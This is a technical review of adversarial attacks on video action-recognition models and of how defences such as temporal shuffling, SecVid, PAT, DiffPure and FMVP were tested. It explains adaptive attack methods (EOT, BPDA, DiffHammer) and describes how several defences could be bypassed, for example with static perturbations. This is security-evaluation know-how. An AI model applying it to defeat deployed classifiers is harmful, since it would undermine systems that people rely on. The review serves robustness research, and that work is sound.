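Expectation over transformation, or EOT, deals with randomness. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many angles. Their best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. The attacker optimises the average loss over random transformations t, using

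∇ E[ L( f(t(x)), y ) ] = E[ ∇L( f(t(x)), y ) ] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇L( f(tᵢ(x)), y ), summed over i = 1, …, k.

In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker draws k new transformations at every PGD step and averages their gradients. In the 2018 study, ten transformations per step were enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT reduced the accuracy to 0%.

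A video defence can also randomise the order of the frames. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence that fills each stretch of the clip with a run of frames copied from a random position nearby. It classifies several shuffled versions and combines the results. With the settings for I3D, which copy runs of four frames from up to three positions away, a 32-frame clip has 419,904 possible orders.

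The defence works against ordinary attacks because each frame's perturbation depends on its place in the clip. Hwang and colleagues showed this by attacking clips with a method very similar to PGD, then making full-length clips that each repeated a single attacked frame. I3D's accuracy rose from 0.3% on the attacked clips to 61.1% on the repeated frames, although every frame still carried its perturbation.

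To apply EOT, the attacker shuffles the clip, computes a gradient for each shuffled frame and assigns it to the original frame it was copied from. A frame that appears twice gets the sum of two gradients, and an omitted frame gets none. The attacker repeats this for k random shuffles and averages the results. Copying frames has an exact gradient, so the attacker does not need BPDA.

Hwang and colleagues tried EOT without success, though attackers in a later study broke the defence. Hwang and colleagues suggest that there are probably too many orders for EOT to cover. But EOT does not need to cover them all, because the sampling error in an average of k gradients shrinks in proportion to 1/√k however many orders exist, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends mainly on its sample size. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that a huge number of random choices may not make a defence much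 harder to attack, because an adversarial example that works for a moderate number of them often works for the rest.

A more serious obstacle is that different orders may require conflicting changes. If some require a brighter pixel and others a darker one, the average gradient is close to zero, and there may be no perturbation within the budget that works for most orders. If no such perturbation exists, the defence has removed adversarial examples rather than made them harder to find. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

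Reordering a video's frames does not change a perturbation that is identical in every frame. Hwang and colleagues computed such static perturbations for undefended models and reduced I3D's accuracy to 17.9%. A fixed pattern can therefore do considerable damage, though less than one that varies over time.

### Which black-box attacks does randomness stop?

Randomness mainly hurts query attacks that rely on scores. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) analyses an image defence that adds fresh random noise to every query. Let ν be the size of this noise and σ the size of the attacker's probes. The noise makes the loss vary by roughly νG, where G is the length of the gradient. Substituting this for s in the earlier formula gives

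cosine ≈ √(n/d) / √(1 + ν²/(2σ²)).

With noise ten times as large as the probe, the attacker needs 51 times as many probes for the same alignment.

A black-box version of EOT submits each input M times and averages the answers, which reduces the noise but leaves fewer queries for new directions. For the same total number of queries, the 1 under the second root becomes M, so by this approximation the attacker does better to try new directions than to repeat old ones. The 2021 paper uses a different approach and reaches a compatible conclusion, that averaging weakens the defence, but only to a limited extent when the noise is large relative to the probe.

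Widening the probe is more promising. Doubling σ cuts the noise term to a quarter, although a very wide probe no longer measures the local slope. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) considers both adaptive methods and concludes that query attackers would still find the defence very difficult to bypass. Noise may therefore protect against attackers who can only send queries, but not against one who has the model's parameters and can compute a complete gradient for each random draw without probes.

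A transfer attack takes no measurements from the target model, so noise cannot spoil them. The attack still fails if the random change destroys the perturbation, but an attacker who knows the kind of randomness can run expectation over transformation (EOT) on a substitute model beforehand.

### What gets past a long purification process

A query attacker needs only outputs, so vanishing gradients inside a purifier don't stop the attack. Uesato and colleagues tested this on PixelDefend, using small images. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the defended classifier kept 75% accuracy against a transfer attack computed on the undefended classifier. When they attacked the complete system with SPSA, which estimates gradients from outputs much as NES does, accuracy fell to 10%.

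The attack needed a lot of computation because every query ran the whole purification process. A slow purifier can therefore pass a test that tightly limits queries or computing time. The transfer attack failed because it was designed without accounting for the purifier.

With full access, an attacker can replace the long process with the identity, as in BPDA, or search only among inputs that the purifier leaves unchanged. The second method, reparameterisation, writes the input as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function chosen so that P(h(z)) = h(z), and searches over z. For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice of h is the defence's own generator. The 2018 study found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures, which a perfect version of the defence would have returned unchanged. The real version altered them because its search for the closest picture was imperfect, so the researchers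 used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

### Removing the traces of known attacks

Some defences leave the gradient intact but remove a feature that certain attacks happen to produce. *Shield* (2018) tested a JPEG-based image defence on adversarial images computed without the defence in place. The paper attributes JPEG's success against two of the attacks to their high-frequency perturbations, which are fine detail that JPEG's rounding destroys.

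But attackers don't have to use fine detail. *Defending against Adversarial Images using Basis Functions Transformations* (2018) proposes an attack that changes only chosen components of an image, such as its low frequencies. The trace also depends on the attack and the data. In the VideoPure experiments on UCF-101, one video model's accuracy against defence-unaware PGD was 8.9% with or without JPEG compression.

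Flicker is a comparable trace in video, since perturbations often change sharply from one frame to the next. A defence could replace each frame with the average of itself and its two neighbours. If the perturbation at some pixel is +4, −4 and +4 in three successive frames, averaging leaves about +1.3 in the middle frame, but a perturbation of +4 in all three stays at +4. The filter would stop many ordinary transfer attacks but let static patterns through, including those of FeatureFool, which adds the same map to every frame.

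Detectors can have the same weakness. Uesato and colleagues used a generative model to flag images it rated improbable. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made with ordinary PGD. They then added the detector's rating to the attack's loss, to steer the search towards images that were both mislabelled and rated probable. At the same false alarm rate, the detector caught none of the resulting images.

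Training can introduce this problem unintentionally. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model trained on examples from one attack can become resistant to that attack in particular, so testing with the same attack will probably overstate its robustness. Whatever the cause, this kind of defence blocks any black-box attack whose perturbations carry the trace and fails against attacks that avoid it.

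### Adversarial clips made in advance

The final source of error lies in the test. A tester attacks the undefended classifier, saves the adversarial clips x′₁, …, x′ₘ, adds the defence P and measures

(1/m) · Σ 1{ f(P(x′ᵢ)) = yᵢ }.

The attacker chose every clip before P existed and never gets to respond to P, so the defence has to handle only these m clips. In the extreme case, software that recognised the saved files and looked up their labels would score 100% without protecting against any other attack.

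Less extreme defences can also benefit, because many attacks stop as soon as the label is wrong, which leaves the clip only just across the classifier's decision boundary. Almost any disturbance may then push it back, even one unrelated to security. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend transfer examples that the substitute model mislabels with high confidence. When Uesato and colleagues used such examples against JPEG on ImageNet at 2/255, the defence kept only 15% accuracy, and SPSA on the complete system reduced that to 0%.

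Outside video, *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that find the right place to click on a screen. Applying JPEG compression or a slight blur to the finished adversarial images cut the success rate of untargeted attacks on one model from 75% to below 21%. The paper states that this does not establish robustness to an attack optimised through the preprocessing.

The designer's choices can make the error larger. Hwang and colleagues chose the shuffling settings for each model by comparing accuracy on clean and attacked clips, then used the same video dataset and the same attack in their main comparison. They also tested other attacks, but the defence's score against this one may be somewhat inflated.

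Testing on a fixed set of adversarial examples can make a defence look effective against any attack run beforehand, including transfer attacks, defence-unaware PGD and query attacks run against the undefended classifier. The result does not apply to an attacker who queries the defended system or puts a copy of the defence in front of a substitute model.

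## Which video defences rest on black-box tests, and why?

Defences for video classifiers first appeared in 2019, and their designers have tested them with widely varying rigour. One of the earliest was tested against an adaptive attack, while SecVid, presented at a major security conference five years later, was tested almost entirely against black-box attacks.

### Early defences based on temporal consistency

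Neighbouring frames of a video usually look alike, so a model should give similar outputs for them. *AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses this regularity to detect attacked frames. The detector takes an earlier frame, estimates how each part of the picture has moved since then, and shifts the pixels to predict the current frame. It then runs the model on both the predicted and the real frame, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much.

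Xiao and colleagues then tried to beat their own detector, AdvIT. Their adaptive attack looked for a perturbation that fooled the model on the real frame and the predicted frames at once. The motion estimator was a neural network, so the attack could use its gradient. The detector could also add random noise to the estimated motion, so the attack used EOT, averaging over 30 random draws at every step. They report that the detection rate hardly changed. AdvIT was therefore not tested only against black-box attacks.

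Jia, Wei and Cao (2019), in *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency*, tried to repair attacked clips as well as detect them. Their system labels each frame separately and computes an exception index:

exception index = (frames whose label differs from those of both neighbours) / (all frames).

If the index is below 0.175, the system treats the clip as clean and passes it to the classifier unchanged. If the index is between 0.175 and 0.3, the system treats only a few frames as altered and rebuilds frames using patches from neighbouring frames. Above 0.3, it treats every frame as altered and runs each one through ComDefend, an image defence that compresses and reconstructs pictures.

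Jia and colleagues tested the repairs on two existing attacks. A sparse attack, which alters a few frames, cut one classifier's accuracy to 31%, and rebuilding frames from their neighbours raised it to 64%. A dense attack, which alters all frames, cut C3D's accuracy to 59%. ComDefend raised this to 73%, but rebuilding frames did not help because the neighbouring frames had been altered too.

They tested the complete system on 500 clean clips and 1,000 adversarial clips, all of which fooled the classifier. Accuracy rose from 26% to 48%. The initial 26% must have come entirely from the clean clips, so if the system left the results on those clips unchanged, it repaired about a third of the adversarial ones.

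In both cases the attack targeted the classifier without the defence. An attacker who knew the detection rule could evade it with a perturbation that gives every frame the same wrong label. The index counts only frames that disagree with their neighbours, so the clip would score zero and go to the classifier without repair. Jia and colleagues did not test such an attack.

Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020), in *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, object that Jia and colleagues tested only in the black-box setting, which leaves resistance to stronger white-box attacks unclear. Lo and Patel (2020) make the same point in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*. Jia and colleagues' paper supports this criticism, since it contains no attack on the defended system, although "defence-unaware" describes its tests better than "black-box". Thakur and Li (2021),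 who reused the same dense attack in *PAT*, class it as white-box because the attacker trains a perturbation generator against the target classifier.

Lo and colleagues also consider defences that denoise the input before classification easy to defeat with adaptive attacks, citing ComDefend as an example. Their own defence, OUDefend, is an extra block in the classifier that restores damaged features. They trained the whole network on adversarial examples and tested it with gradient attacks. On UCF-101, PGD at 4/255 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.9% to 2.6%, while the network with OUDefend had 34.2% accuracy under the same attack. The same training without the block gave 33.9%, so nearly all the protection came from the training.

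These scores are lower than the 64% and 73% that Jia and colleagues reported, but they come from a harder test. PGD took only five steps, however, so a longer attack might well have lowered these scores further.

PAT is a detector, and its designers went back to attacking only the classifier. For each frame, it computes a "transition frame", the average of the two neighbouring frames minus the frame itself:

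transition frame = (previous + next) / 2 − current.

This removes most of the static background and makes many perturbations easier to see. A neural network then classifies the frame as attacked or clean. Thakur and Li report that PAT detected 93% of videos altered by the sparse attack on UCF-101 and 88% of those altered by the dense one.

Neither attack targeted the detector. If an attacker adds the same pattern p to every frame, it cancels out in the detector's formula, since (p + p)/2 − p = 0, apart from slight effects where pixel values reach their limits. Static patterns like this did considerable damage to undefended models in tests by Hwang and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tried them on the classifiers that PAT protected, but an attacker would not need to compute any gradient through the detector to use them.

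### SecVid

The most detailed example of black-box testing is SecVid. Song, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *Correction-based Defense Against Adversarial Video Attacks via Discretization-Enhanced Video Compressive Sensing*, presented it at the USENIX Security conference. SecVid is a purifier that processes each frame in three stages:

1. A neural network converts the frame into a sparse representation, which has four times as many channels but consists mostly of values near zero.
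2. K-means clustering, a method for grouping similar data, replaces the contents of this representation with the nearest of 1,024 cluster centres learned from training videos.
3. A second neural network reconstructs the frame from the result.

The designers train SecVid on the classifier's original training videos. They call it a "black-box" module because they need no adversarial examples and no access to the classifier. The term here does not refer to what an attacker knows.

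Song and colleagues reason that adversarial perturbations vary smoothly, and that the jumps between cluster centres break them up. In their tests of one attack on C3D with UCF-101, SecVid corrected 92% of the altered clips with clustering and 50% without it. But clustering, like rounding, leaves an attacker without a usable gradient.

The test set contained 3,911 adversarial videos made for C3D and I3D on UCF-101 and HMDB-51. They came from three attack methods:

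- StyleFool changes a video's colours and textures, then refines the result.
- U3D adds computer-generated noise patterns that work on many different videos. It supplied 1,806 of the 3,911 clips.
- GEO-TRAP is the query attack that shifts and zooms a single frame of noise.

Song and colleagues used five attack types, counting the targeted and untargeted versions of StyleFool and GEO-TRAP separately. They state that all five are black-box. They kept only videos that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it, then ran the attacked versions through SecVid.

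SecVid restored the correct label on 79% to 100% of the clips across the twenty combinations of attack, classifier and dataset. AdvIT, which had withstood its designers' adaptive attack, detected only 9% to 31% of the same clips. Song and colleagues attribute AdvIT's low detection rate to newer attacks that keep neighbouring frames consistent. So a defence can pass one adaptive test and still fail against attacks that its designers did not think of.

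The attacker in the paper's threat model is much stronger than the attackers in these tests. That attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, including its parameters, gradients and training data, and could run PGD on it. None of the five attacks requires such access. Even PGD on the classifier would not have taken the defence into account. A direct test would compute the attack on SecVid and the classifier together.

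Song and colleagues give two reasons for using only black-box attacks. The first is that the code for certain white-box video attacks was not public. That explains why they left out those attacks, but it doesn't explain why they left out PGD, which is a short procedure. Lo and colleagues had already released the code for OUDefend, which trains on PGD examples, and Song and colleagues used OUDefend for comparison.

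Their second reason is that SecVid should work about equally well against white-box attacks, because it corrects the video without depending on the classifier. This assumes that white-box perturbations would resemble the black-box ones. But an attacker who computes gradients through SecVid can look for perturbations that survive the clustering, which none of the five tested attacks did.

### An adaptive test with random noise

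The paper includes one test that Song and colleagues call adaptive. They placed a square of random noise over 5% of each frame and made 75 adversarial videos for each pairing of classifier and dataset. SecVid labelled between 72.0% and 89.3% of them correctly, while DiffPure, an image purifier that the team adapted to video, labelled between 65.3% and 72.0% correctly. In the closest comparison, SecVid scored 74.7% and DiffPure 72.0%, a difference of two videos.

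SecVid relies on sparsity, meaning a representation in which most values are near zero. Song and colleagues chose patches because they are sparse too, but in the different sense that a patch covers only a small part of the picture. The paper describes nothing that adjusts the noise in response to SecVid's output or to a gradient computed through it. Their slides list the patches as the only adaptive attack.

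A stronger adaptive attack would be fairly simple to build. Both of SecVid's neural networks have ordinary gradients. Since each cluster centre is close to the values it replaces, an attacker could use BPDA to treat the clustering stage as the identity function when computing gradients, then run PGD on the complete system.

### How to read the high scores

Song and colleagues also raised the perturbation budget in tests of C3D on UCF-101. Against untargeted GEO-TRAP, SecVid scored 100% at 8/255, 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. They take this as evidence of a strong defence.

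At 64/255, however, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a quarter of its full range. For example, the attacker could blend any other video into the clip at 25% opacity. SecVid and C3D are very unlikely to withstand every allowed change on every clip.

The attack method offers a simpler explanation. According to the slides, the attacker queries the model until it is fooled. A larger budget makes the undefended classifier easier to fool, but the attack doesn't aim the extra change at SecVid, so the score can stay flat however large the budget becomes.

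The results for U3D suggest the same. SecVid's score rose from 92.3% at a budget of 8/255 to 95.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy on a fixed set of clips cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a larger budget can still use every smaller perturbation. The increase must come from the attack or the choice of clips.

SecVid also outscored adversarial training, which restored the correct label on only 38% to 65% of the clips. But the attacker had optimised the clips against an ordinary classifier rather than either defence. The ranking shows only which defence coped better with those perturbations, and it could reverse under attacks built for each one. Thermometer encoding lost its apparent advantage under such attacks in the 2018 study of image defences.

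The adversarially trained models may also have been weak examples of adversarial training. Lo and Patel note that such training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but I3D's accuracy on clean HMDB-51 videos was 62.5% both with and without it.

Some of SecVid's success may come from clips that were only just across the classifier's decision boundary. SecVid changes every clip considerably. Its reconstructions generally score below 30 decibels on a standard measure of picture quality, which corresponds to a typical error of more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. A change at least as large as the perturbation in an 8/255 attack could push a borderline clip back to the right label.

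But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a defence that adds ordinary random noise restored only 6% to 32% of the same clips. SecVid therefore probably removes something that these perturbations have in common. It is not known whether it would also remove perturbations designed to withstand it.

SecVid has not been tested against an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier, let alone one who also knows the defence. An adaptive attack might fail or lower the scores only slightly, so none of this shows that SecVid is broken.

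Later research does not seem to have settled the matter. *Query-Efficient Video Adversarial Attack with Stylized Logo on Service Computing* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests its black-box attack on three defences other than SecVid. SecVid is also absent from the ten defences in the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, and from the comparisons in *FMVP* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes another video purifier.

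### Why designers use weaker tests

Computing time is part of the reason. Song and colleagues needed about six weeks to make their adversarial videos. Targeted StyleFool took three weeks, untargeted StyleFool and the two versions of GEO-TRAP took one week each, and U3D took six hours. At that rate, separately attacking each of the eight defences they compared, including SecVid, would have taken nearly a year, whereas one set of videos could be used to test all of them and every variant of SecVid.

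Computing time does not explain why they avoided gradients, though. Even GEO-TRAP's untargeted attacks needed more than 500 queries on average. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, 100 steps of PGD take about as long as 300 queries.

SecVid is also fast. With it in place, the classifiers took 14 to 34 milliseconds per video on the team's hardware. At those speeds, 1,000 steps of PGD through the complete system would take roughly 40 to 100 seconds per clip, or less than three hours for 100 clips. Unlike VideoPure, SecVid has no long chain of denoising steps to make the gradient hard to compute.

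Limits on computation can weaken gradient tests too. One attack that Lo and Patel used places an altered rectangle on each frame. The original version, designed for images, searches for the most damaging position, but Lo and Patel chose positions at random to save computation.

The amount of computation adversarial training requires also affects which defences people build. Tang and colleagues, who designed FMVP, consider adversarial training impractical for large video models and favour purification. Purifiers sit in front of an unchanged classifier, so researchers can easily attack the classifier alone and add the defence afterwards.

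Missing code is another obstacle. Thakur and Li ask readers to e-mail them for PAT's code. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (2026), a study of defences for video language models, includes only defences with a public, reproducible implementation. Of its eleven defences, ten were designed for images and only VideoPure was designed for video. Such a rule is sensible, but it means nobody retests a defence without usable code, so its original scores remain the only ones.

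Image researchers have had shared attack libraries and public rankings for years. Plinskiy and colleagues describe work on video robustness as spread across "scattered, incompatible implementations", and they built a benchmark to change that. It includes gradient attacks and a standard way to add new defences, so missing attack code is a weaker excuse for relying on black-box tests than it was in 2024. But the team uses an adaptive attack only if the defence has a usable gradient or an approximation to one, and otherwise marks the test as non-adaptive.

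Researchers also reuse attacks to make their results comparable. Thakur and Li tested PAT with the same sparse and dense attacks that Jia and colleagues had used, and compared their results with figures for the earlier detectors. Song and colleagues took their perturbation budget from the U3D paper and cited earlier attack papers to justify their sample sizes. A fixed set of attacks makes such comparisons easy, but an adaptive attack has to be tailored to each defence. Defence designers who build one do extra work and will probably report lower scores than competitors who don't.

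Some researchers also argue that real attackers rarely have access to a model's parameters. This is a reason to choose black-box tests, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of testing.

The table shows what attackers knew in the designers' own tests. A "yes" means the designers tried an attack that took the defence into account, whether or not the attack was strong.

| Defence | Attacks in the designers' tests | Did any attack take the defence into account? |
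|---|---|---|
| AdvIT (Xiao and colleagues, 2019) | Attacks on the model alone, and one on the model and detector together | Yes |
| Detector with two repairs (Jia and colleagues, 2019) | One sparse and one dense attack on the classifier | No |
| MultiBN (Lo and Patel, 2020) | PGD on whole frames, rectangles, borders or scattered pixels | Yes, the defence is part of the network |
| OUDefend (Lo and colleagues, 2020) | Six kinds of gradient attack | Yes, the defence is part of the network |
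| PAT (Thakur and Li, 2021) | One sparse and one dense attack on the classifier | No |
| Temporal shuffling (Hwang and colleagues, 2021) | Attacks on the classifier, and an attempt with EOT | Yes |
| SecVid (Song and colleagues, 2024) | Five black-box attack types, and patches of random noise | Only in the choice of patches |
| VideoPure (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) | Black-box, defence-unaware and adaptive attacks | Yes |
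| FMVP (Tang and colleagues, 2026) | PGD, a second gradient attack called CW, and an adaptive attack called DiffHammer | Yes |

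## What happened when video defences met attackers who knew them?

Only a few video defences have faced attackers who took them into account. Temporal shuffling has been tested most thoroughly, because its designers attacked it themselves and three later papers re-tested it along with other defences. Several defences kept more than 70% accuracy against an attacker who ignored them but less than 15% against one who took them into account.

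### Why temporal shuffling looked strong

Hwang and colleagues based the defence on two observations about action recognition models. The first is that they depend little on the order of the frames. The team took 1,900 clips from Kinetics-400 that I3D and three other models all labelled correctly, then made still videos by repeating a single frame for the length of the clip. I3D labelled 69.1% of these still videos correctly, presumably because one frame can be enough to identify an action, as when it shows a rider on a horse.

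The second observation is that perturbations depend heavily on their position in time. I3D was 61.1% accurate on repeated attacked frames, not far below its 69.1% on clean ones.

Shuffling should therefore harm the attack much more than the video, and in the main comparison it did. With shuffling, I3D correctly labelled 97.7% of clean clips and 94.1% of attacked clips, compared with 0.3% of attacked clips without the defence. The attack was closely related to PGD, with 30 steps and a budget of 4/255, and was computed on the undefended model. Two defences from image research did much worse. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input, scored 44.4%, and denoised smoothing, which uses a trained denoiser, scored 60.1%.

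Shuffling was less effective on a model called X3D, where it scored only 37.6% against the same attack. Hwang and colleagues found that perturbations against X3D often still work when moved to a nearby frame, so reordering the frames disrupts them less.

### The designers' own adaptive attack

Hwang and colleagues reported in the first version of their paper, from 2021, that EOT had not worked against shuffling. The revised version, from December 2023, includes an EOT attack that worked against it.

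| Model | No defence, ordinary attack | Shuffling, ordinary attack | Shuffling, attack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.3% | 94.1% | 0.6% |
| SlowFast | 2.3% | 89.1% | 2.6% |
| ir-CSN | 8.3% | 70.3% | 6.2% |
| X3D | 1.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

Against this attacker, the defended models did about as badly as undefended models do against the ordinary attack. The two smoothing defences also fell below 1% on I3D, so shuffling's lead of 50 percentage points over randomised smoothing disappeared. The result also contradicts the team's earlier suggestion that there were too many frame orders for EOT to cover.

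Adding EOT to a weaker attack had much less effect. With EOT, the flickering attack, which can change only the overall colour of each frame, left I3D at 59.2%. The one frame attack, which perturbs a single frame, left it at 96.9% with EOT. A tester who ran only the one frame attack could truthfully report a score of nearly 97% under an adaptive evaluation.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that defending against the strongest combination, which reduced accuracy to 0.6%, "remains challenging". Their abstract does not mention this difficulty, and their conclusion describes the defence's performance as high without giving the 0.6% figure.

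### Perturbations that shuffling cannot move

The paper's data also suggest a simpler attack that does not require averaging over shuffles. Static perturbations are the same in every frame, so shuffling the frames does not change them. Computed at 4/255, these perturbations cut undefended I3D's accuracy to 17.9%, SlowFast's to 27.5%, ir-CSN's to 26.6% and X3D's to 8.3%.

Hwang and colleagues did not test the defence against these patterns, so its accuracy against them can only be inferred. Shuffling the frames barely changes how I3D labels a clean clip, so the defended model would probably score far below 94.1%. It might still score somewhat above 17.9%, because the attacker computed each pattern for the original frame order.

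### The re-test in the VideoPure paper

Jiang and colleagues compared VideoPure with several existing defences, including temporal shuffling and DiffPure. DiffPure, an image defence that they adapted to video, adds enough random noise to drown out the perturbation and then removes the noise with a diffusion model. They tested a DDPM version, which removes the noise in about a hundred small steps with fresh randomness along the way, and a DDIM version, which takes six larger steps without added randomness.

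The table gives accuracy on 101 clips from UCF-101 at 4/255. The classifier is a non-local network, in which each position in the clip can draw on information from every other position.

| Attack | Takes the defence into account? | No defence | Temporal shuffling | DiffPure (DDPM) | DiffPure (DDIM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | No | 8.9% | 84.1% | 88.2% | 85.1% |
| Temporal translation | No | 11.8% | 12.9% | 72.3% | 54.5% |
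| PGD with BPDA | Yes | – | 12.9% | 72.3% | 41.6% |
| PGD with Diffattack | Yes | – | – | 65.4% | 22.8% |
| EOT with BPDA | Yes | – | 5.9% | 39.6% | 13.9% |

The first and third rows offer the cleanest comparison because both attacks used ten steps of PGD and the same budget. The main difference is that the attacker in the third row ran the defence at every step, which reduced accuracy with shuffling from 84.1% to 12.9%. Averaging over 20 random shuffles per step reduced it further, to 5.9%.

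BPDA estimates gradients crudely here because it treats the defence as the identity function when computing them. If shuffling copies frame 7 into position 9, the attacker applies frame 7's gradient to frame 9. The attack probably worked anyway because nearby frames look alike and each step used a new shuffle, so the errors partly averaged out.

Temporal translation was nearly as damaging, although the attacker ignored the defence. The method averages gradients over time-shifted copies of the clip, and Wei and colleagues developed it to help perturbations transfer between models. Jiang and colleagues computed the attack on the undefended classifier itself. Accuracy with shuffling was 12.9%, a gain of about one correctly classified clip over no defence.

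This is probably because shuffling also moves frames by a few positions, so a perturbation that works at several shifts already withstands much of what the defence does. The right kind of attack can therefore defeat a defence even if the attacker chose it for an unrelated purpose.

The pattern held for SlowFast and for Kinetics-400. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, shuffling kept between 74.2% and 86.0% accuracy against defence-unaware PGD, but at most 12.9% against any other attack in this comparison. With about 100 clips per test, sampling error cannot explain differences this large. The team had an interest in showing that rival defences were weak and had to reproduce those defences themselves. But a faulty reproduction is unlikely to explain the shuffling result, which closely matches what the designers of shuffling found.

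### DiffPure fell more slowly

DiffPure's scores depended much more on the choice of adaptive attack. BPDA reduced the DDIM version's accuracy to 41.6%, while Diffattack, which computes the gradient through the purifier in segments to save memory, reduced it to 22.8%. For the DDPM version, a better gradient made less difference, but averaging over the purifier's randomness with EOT reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 39.6%.

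Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, on 30 clips. The DDPM version labelled eight clips correctly (26.7%), and shuffling labelled one correctly. They kept the sample small because one component of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours on a single video. Anyone who had tested only with BPDA would have reported a robust accuracy of about 72% for the DDPM version, even though BPDA is an adaptive attack.

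When the team raised the perturbation budget from 4/255 to 8/255, the DDPM version's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 82.2% against defence-unaware PGD and from 72.3% to 40.6% against PGD with BPDA. The gap between the two tests therefore grew from 16 to 42 percentage points.

Designers can also build DiffPure for video around different diffusion models. The figures above come from a model trained on video. With Guided Diffusion, an image model, the DDPM version scored 80.2% against defence-unaware PGD and 31.7% against PGD with BPDA. The two versions score similarly on the first test but differ by about 40 points on the second.

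### How DiffHammer attacks a random defence

EOT works poorly when a defence's random choices require conflicting changes to the input. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this often happens with diffusion purifiers, because different runs may have different weaknesses.

Suppose three runs give gradients of +1, +1 and −2 for the same pixel value. The average is zero, so EOT doesn't change the pixel. If the attacker ignores the third run, the average is positive and the next step raises the pixel value, which may fool the model in the other two runs.

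DiffHammer automates this choice. At every step, the attacker:

1. purifies the current input several times with fresh random choices, and records the loss and the gradient at the classifier's input for each run;
2. estimates which single change would fool as many of these runs as possible;
3. gives each run a weight between 0 and 1, according to how likely that change is to fool it;
4. computes a weighted average of the gradients, sends it back through one representative run of the purifier, and updates the input.

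EOT averages the gradients ∇Lᵢ, while DiffHammer averages qᵢ∇Lᵢ, where qᵢ is the weight of run i. If all the runs share a weakness, every weight is 1 and the two averages are equal. Backpropagating through the purifier once rather than once per run also saves computation, because that pass requires the most computation.

Wang and colleagues also point out that a randomised defence may label the same adversarial input correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If it errs with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it labels all M submissions correctly is (1 − p) to the power of M. An input that fools the defence 20% of the time therefore has about an 89% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts.

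In image tests at 8/255, 46.3% of the attacked pictures fooled DiffPure on some runs but not on others. A test that submits each picture once misses much of the risk from repeated attempts. This matters when an attacker needs only one success, such as when logging in with a forged face.

DiffHammer's advantage over EOT was smaller in the team's tests on small CIFAR-10 pictures. At 4/255, PGD with EOT reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 69.8% and DiffHammer reduced it to 66.6%, though DiffHammer came close to the best result in 26 iterations while PGD needed 125. A large drop in accuracy under DiffHammer may therefore come as much from taking the defence into account as from the selective weighting.

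In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) are also sceptical of diffusion purifiers. They attribute the defences' apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients and improper evaluation protocols, and argue that gradient attacks can use the diffusion model itself to fool the classifier.

### The 2026 comparison

Tang and colleagues used DiffHammer to test their own video purifier, FMVP, and five rival systems. FMVP replaces randomly chosen pixel values with noise, which breaks up the perturbation. A neural network then moves the damaged clip towards a clean one in about ten steps. The team trained two versions on examples from particular attacks and a general version on clips with random noise.

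The rivals included temporal shuffling, both versions of DiffPure and two defences that need a short introduction:

- *Defending Video Recognition Model Against Adversarial Perturbations via Defense Patterns* (2024) proposes adding specially computed patterns to the frames. A designer derives them from an existing classifier, which does not need retraining.
- *FlowPure* (2025) describes an image purifier that learns a continuous path from adversarial inputs to clean ones. The paper reports separate results for attackers who ignore the purifier and for adaptive white-box attackers.

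The table shows the results for C3D on UCF-101 at 8/255. PGD targeted the classifier alone, and DiffHammer targeted the complete system.

| Defence | PGD | DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|
| FMVP, trained on PGD examples | 84% | 20% |
| FMVP, general version | 78% | 31% |
| FlowPure | 77% | 12% |
| Temporal shuffling | 74% | 6% |
| DiffPure (DDIM) | 72% | 11% |
| DiffPure (DDPM) | 70% | 8% |
| Defence patterns | 56% | 19% |

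Every score fell by at least 37 points, and the ranking changed. Defence patterns were the weakest of the rival defences under PGD but the strongest under DiffHammer. Temporal shuffling was the second-best rival under PGD but the worst under DiffHammer. Further tests added I3D and a second dataset, HMDB-51. In all four combinations of model and dataset, defence patterns went from weakest to strongest and shuffling came last under DiffHammer.

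The ranking of FMVP's own versions also changed with the attack. The version trained on PGD examples scored best against PGD, but the general version did better against DiffHammer. Someone choosing by PGD score would therefore have picked the version that was weaker against an informed attacker. Tang and colleagues suggest that the general version avoids overfitting to fixed perturbation patterns.

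### How far to trust these figures

The attacks in the two columns differ in search effort as well as in the attacker's knowledge. PGD ran for ten steps, while DiffHammer ran for 50, with five random draws at each step and up to three restarts. Some of the drop may therefore come from the longer search. Jiang and colleagues kept the number of PGD steps the same, so their experiments are better evidence of the effect of knowledge alone.

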